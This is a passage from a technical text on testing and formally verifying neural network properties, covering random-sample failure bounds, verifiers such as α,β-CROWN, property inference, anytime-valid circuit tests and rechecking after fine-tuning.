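Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from the distribution the model will face, and the regularity holds on all of them. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^n. For n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, this is about 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, when no failures are seen, the upper limit is about 3/n. A single failure among the 3,000 inputs would raise the limit to about 0.16%. The calculation does not depend on the model's size, so it works as well for a large language model as for the two-digit addition network.

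The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. A shift that makes some inputs up to 50 times as frequent raises the limit from 0.1% to 5%. To keep the limit at 0.1% after such a shift, the tester would need about 150,000 inputs without a failure.

No limit holds for inputs that could not occur in the sampled distribution, such as the carry cascades missing from the addition network's training set. If the tester instead drew 100 sums from all 10,000, there would be about a 99% chance of drawing at least one cascade.

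The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test inputs to build or choose the model. If a developer fine-tunes a model on the inputs it failed and then repeats the same test, a perfect score does not limit how often the model could fail on other inputs.

Many checks, like the swapping test for sums, don't require knowing the correct answer. A behavioural test suite transforms ordinary inputs in ways that should leave the output unchanged or change it predictably, such as changing an actor's name in a film review. It then compares the outputs for the original and transformed inputs. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

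People usually write these suites by hand, using the transformations they can think of. A perfect score shows that the model handles those cases but doesn't limit its failure rate in use. The 3/n limit applies if the tester draws both the starting inputs and the transformations at random, and then only to the kind of transformations sampled.

### Proving a property for every input

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region, or to find an input that violates it. Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

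y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2).

Each "max" is a ReLU, a common type of neuron that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The property to prove is that y is never more than 1.

Interval bounds, the method that takes the least compute, track the lowest and highest values each neuron can take. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output does too, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property. For y to reach 2, x2 would have to be 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second, but interval bounds don't account for both neurons receiving the same x2.

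The proof has two cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, both neurons pass on their values, and y = x1 − x2 + x2 = x1. If x1 is smaller, the first neuron gives 0 and y = x2. In both cases y is at most 1.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the weight on the second neuron from 1 to 1.1. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 the output is then 1.1, so the property fails. It fails for about 13% of inputs drawn uniformly from the region. The old proof was correct, but it no longer applies because it assumed a weight of 1.

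A network with N such neurons can have up to 2^N cases, so verifiers split a case only when their bounds are too loose to settle it. They also use tighter bounds than intervals. For example, α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron's output with straight lines, which preserves some of the links between neurons. It won the annual verification competition in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

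### What size of network verifiers handle

The two competition reports give the same sizes for the networks in these five benchmarks:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image classification with vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classification with 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
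| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Image classification with VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks entered, and the tools may not have proved every property of them. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. Difficulty also depends on the property, since some VGG16 tasks allow only one pixel to change and others allow all 150,528 pixel values to change.

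Transformers are harder to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. The transformer benchmark is therefore limited to networks of two or three layers, with three attention heads each. The property to verify is that the predicted class stays the same when every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. Qwen3-4B, the small language model that learned to put its answers in boxes, has about 50,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these networks.

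Kaulen and colleagues also describe a benchmark that applies verification to text. Its designers took sentences a user might write to a chatbot, such as a question about whether it is a robot, and produced variants by changing characters, words or whole sentences. They used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and computed the smallest box that contains all the variants of one sentence. The verifier must prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the same label everywhere in the box.

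Unlike a behavioural test suite, such a proof covers rewordings that nobody wrote, but only if their numbers fall inside the box. The proof applies only to the small classifier, not to the language model that produces the numbers.

Verifiers can also have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result, and one benchmark consists entirely of false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so any verifier that claims to prove one is faulty. Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a property that holds with almost no margin can fail when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their stricter rules for 2026 make the treatment of these borderline cases reproducible but don't remove the problem.

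### Finding properties worth checking

A verifier needs a property to check, and for most networks nobody has written one down. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to extract candidates from the network itself. The method records which neurons in a layer are on (above zero) or off for many inputs, then trains a decision tree, a classifier made of yes-or-no questions, to predict the network's output from these records. Each path through the tree gives a candidate rule, such as "if neurons 3 and 8 are on and neuron 5 is off, the output is class 2". A verifier can then try to prove the rule for all inputs.

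In the small network above, one such rule is that the output does not depend on x1 when the first neuron is off. This rule still holds after the second weight rises to 1.1, but the bound y ≤ 1 no longer does.

Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft when and how to turn. A rule in the fifth layer for the output "clear of conflict" matched 109,417 of their 384,221 recorded inputs. They could not prove the first version of the rule, so they added conditions until 48 of the layer's 50 neurons had a fixed state. The proof then took less than five minutes.

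The method also found an invariance that nobody had specified. For one combination of distance and angles between the aircraft, the rule that led to "clear of conflict" did not depend on either aircraft's speed. Aviation experts confirmed that this was a valid and new property of the network.

A rule in the middle of the network can also speed up other proofs. To prove that every input in a region leads to "clear of conflict", the researchers first proved that the rule in layer 5 implies this output, and then that every input in the region satisfies the rule. These steps took five minutes and two minutes, while a direct proof took 31 minutes. For another property, a direct proof had not finished after 12 hours. The researchers split the problem into parts, ran them in parallel, and completed the proof in a few hours.

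Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) automated the method in *Prophecy*, a tool that can also use rules about the size of activations. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, they proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, within a box around the training images that satisfied the rule. For a rule about the digit 2, the solver ruled out six of the nine other digits but ran out of time on the remaining three, after 20 minutes in total.

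They also tried the tool on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. They looked for one rule that predicts when CLIP labels pictures of cars and trucks correctly and another that predicts when it labels them wrongly. Both rules were right on every training image they matched, but on the test images the rule for correct labels was right only 67% of the time, and the rule for wrong labels only 36%.

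The published percentages imply that CLIP had labelled 100 of the 149 test images correctly (also 67%) and 49 wrongly (33%), so the rules did about as well as chance. This is unsurprising because the tree could choose among 263,168 activation values but had only 348 training images, so some values would separate the two groups by coincidence. A rule inferred from activations is only a hypothesis until the tester proves it or tests it on new inputs.

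### Testing a claim about a mechanism

A claim about a circuit concerns what happens when someone changes the network's activations, so a random sample has to include interventions as well as inputs. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) requires the tester to state in advance which inputs and interventions the claim covers. Each run draws one input and one intervention at random and scores the result from 0 to 1. The claim is about the average score over all possible draws.

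One experiment tested GPT-2 small on completing a sentence with the right name. Each input was a pair of prompts, one normal and one corrupted. The intervention copied the activations of the circuit's attention heads from the normal run into the corrupted run. The score was the share of the model's preference for the right name that this restored, clipped to between 0 and 1.

Testers often watch the results as they arrive and stop when the evidence looks strong enough. This invalidates the usual calculation, which assumes a fixed number of runs, because someone who looks after every run has many chances to stop at a lucky moment. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which give a new range for the average after each run. With 95% probability, all the ranges contain the true average. Such tests are called anytime-valid because the tester can stop at any point without weakening the guarantee.

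The tighter of the two methods in the paper resembles a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets before each run that the score will be above 0.90. If the true average is 0.90, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches 20, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the average is higher than 0.90.

Asiaee limits the size of the bets, so even a perfect score multiplies the money by at most 1.05. Since 1.05^62 is just over 20, the tester needs at least 62 runs. If the number of runs were fixed in advance, 29 perfect scores would be enough, so being able to stop at any time requires more runs.

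| Attention heads in the circuit | Estimated average score | Runs to show at least 0.90 | Runs to show at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The number of runs needed rises steeply as the threshold approaches the true average, as does the minimum based on D*. The simpler method, whose ranges depend only on the number of runs, needed 1,875 runs to show that the 13-head circuit met the 0.90 threshold, and 2,000 runs were not enough to show that it met 0.95.

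A tester can also search for failures without biasing the result. For example, they might draw 70% of the interventions from the stated distribution and 30% from a set they suspect will cause failures. The tester then weights each score by the intervention's probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. No weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so a single result can't dominate the average. In Asiaee's experiments, this method was better for finding failures than for confirming a high score. In one case it took 131 runs instead of 64 to show a score of 0.90.

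The result depends heavily on the chosen interventions. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a digit classifier that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When each of these neurons' values had a 10% chance of being replaced with the same neuron's value from another image, the simplified network agreed with the original in 99.0% of cases. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%.

The guarantee also concerns an average score, and an average of 0.97 could mean that the circuit restores 97% of the preference on every prompt, or all of it on 97% of prompts and none on the rest. A stability claim limits how often a regularity fails, so it is better to score each run as a pass or a fail. As Asiaee points out, the method doesn't establish that the score measures the right thing. Several different circuits for the same behaviour could all pass.

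### Reusing a proof after the weights change

The most direct way to check a fine-tuned network is to rerun the verifier on the same property. The new proof can be harder to find even if the network behaves almost identically. One competition benchmark uses networks rewritten so that their outputs stay the same but more neurons switch between on and off within the input region being checked, which gives the verifier more cases to consider. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect by accident.

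Parts of an old proof may still help after a weight changes. In the small network, the same two cases work for the new weight. The output is x1 + 0.1·x2 when x1 is at least as large as x2, and 1.1·x2 otherwise. Both are at most 1.1, which is the right limit for the new network.

A developer could also reuse part of each proof for the aircraft network after fine-tuning. The step from the inputs to the rule in layer 5 involves only the first five layers. If the developer fine-tunes only the later layers, this step remains valid, and only the step from the rule to the output needs a new proof. If fine-tuning changes every layer, both steps need new proofs, although the old rule is still a reasonable first guess.

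A developer can also prepare for fine-tuning by proving a property for a whole range of weights. For example, if the second weight of the small network is anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, the output is at most 1.1. This bound covers every fine-tuned version whose second weight stays in that range and whose other weights don't change. Ladner and colleagues report that the latest version of the verifier NNV can handle changes in weights. The competition's new file format also allows a property to refer to several networks, so a developer could use a verifier to check that the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models never differ by more than a given amount.

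### Why limits based on the size of the weight change are too loose

One might hope to avoid a new proof by calculating how far the output can move when the weights change by a known amount. Consider a network f that alternates L weight matrices with ReLU neurons and has no additive constants. Let s_i be the largest factor by which the i-th matrix can lengthen a vector, and d_i the same factor for the change that fine-tuning made to that matrix. For any input x, with |x| as its length, the fine-tuned network f′ satisfies

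|f′(x) − f(x)| ≤ |x| · [(s_1 + d_1)(s_2 + d_2)…(s_L + d_L) − s_1·s_2·…·s_L].

This is useful when only the last layer changes. For example, if the activations that reach it have length at most 10 and d for this layer is 0.01, no class score can change by more than 0.1. A class that led by more than 0.2 before fine-tuning therefore still leads afterwards.

With many layers, the limit quickly becomes useless. Suppose a network has 30 layers, each of which can at most double the length of a vector, and fine-tuning changes each matrix by only 0.1% of that factor. The limit on the output's movement is then about 33 million times the length of the input. If no layer could lengthen vectors, the same relative change would give a limit of about 3% of the input's length.

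The formula is so loose because it assumes the worst case at every layer at once, where each layer receives the vector it lengthens most and the changes in all the layers push the output in the same direction. The interval bounds for the small network had a similar error, because they allowed x2 to be 0 and 1 at the same time, and such errors compound from layer to layer. Attention makes the calculation even harder because it multiplies activations by one another, so the effect of a weight change also depends on how large the activations are. A verifier could find tighter limits by tracking how these values depend on one another, but it would have to handle the whole model.

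### Testing again after each round of fine-tuning

For large language models, the practical option is to repeat the tests whenever the weights change. Testing only when the new training data seem relevant is risky. In one experiment, training on generic examples that never mentioned a previously added behaviour removed up to 88% of its effect.

If the regularity held on all 3,000 new random inputs, the tester again gets a limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate. To find out what fine-tuning changed, the tester can run both versions on the same inputs and count those on which only one version fails. Asiaee recommends such paired comparisons for two explanations of a model, because the differences between their scores often vary less than the separate scores.

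Repeated testing needs larger samples. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model and calculates a 95% limit for each, they may expect one limit to be wrong. Dividing the 5% error probability by 20 keeps the chance of any wrong limit below 5%. For a failure-rate limit of 0.1%, each version needs about 6,000 inputs without a failure instead of 3,000. Without this correction, a developer who releases whichever version passed may have chosen one that passed by chance.

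A claim that a regularity will survive future fine-tuning requires a sample of fine-tuning runs, because each run produces a new function. A developer could repeat the procedure with new random seeds and new examples drawn from the same source, and test the regularity after each run. If it survived 59 runs out of 59, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such runs break it. For a large model this would be very expensive, and the limit would apply only to that procedure, not to runs with different data, such as the 2% of contrary examples that nearly eliminated the charter policy in the trading experiment.
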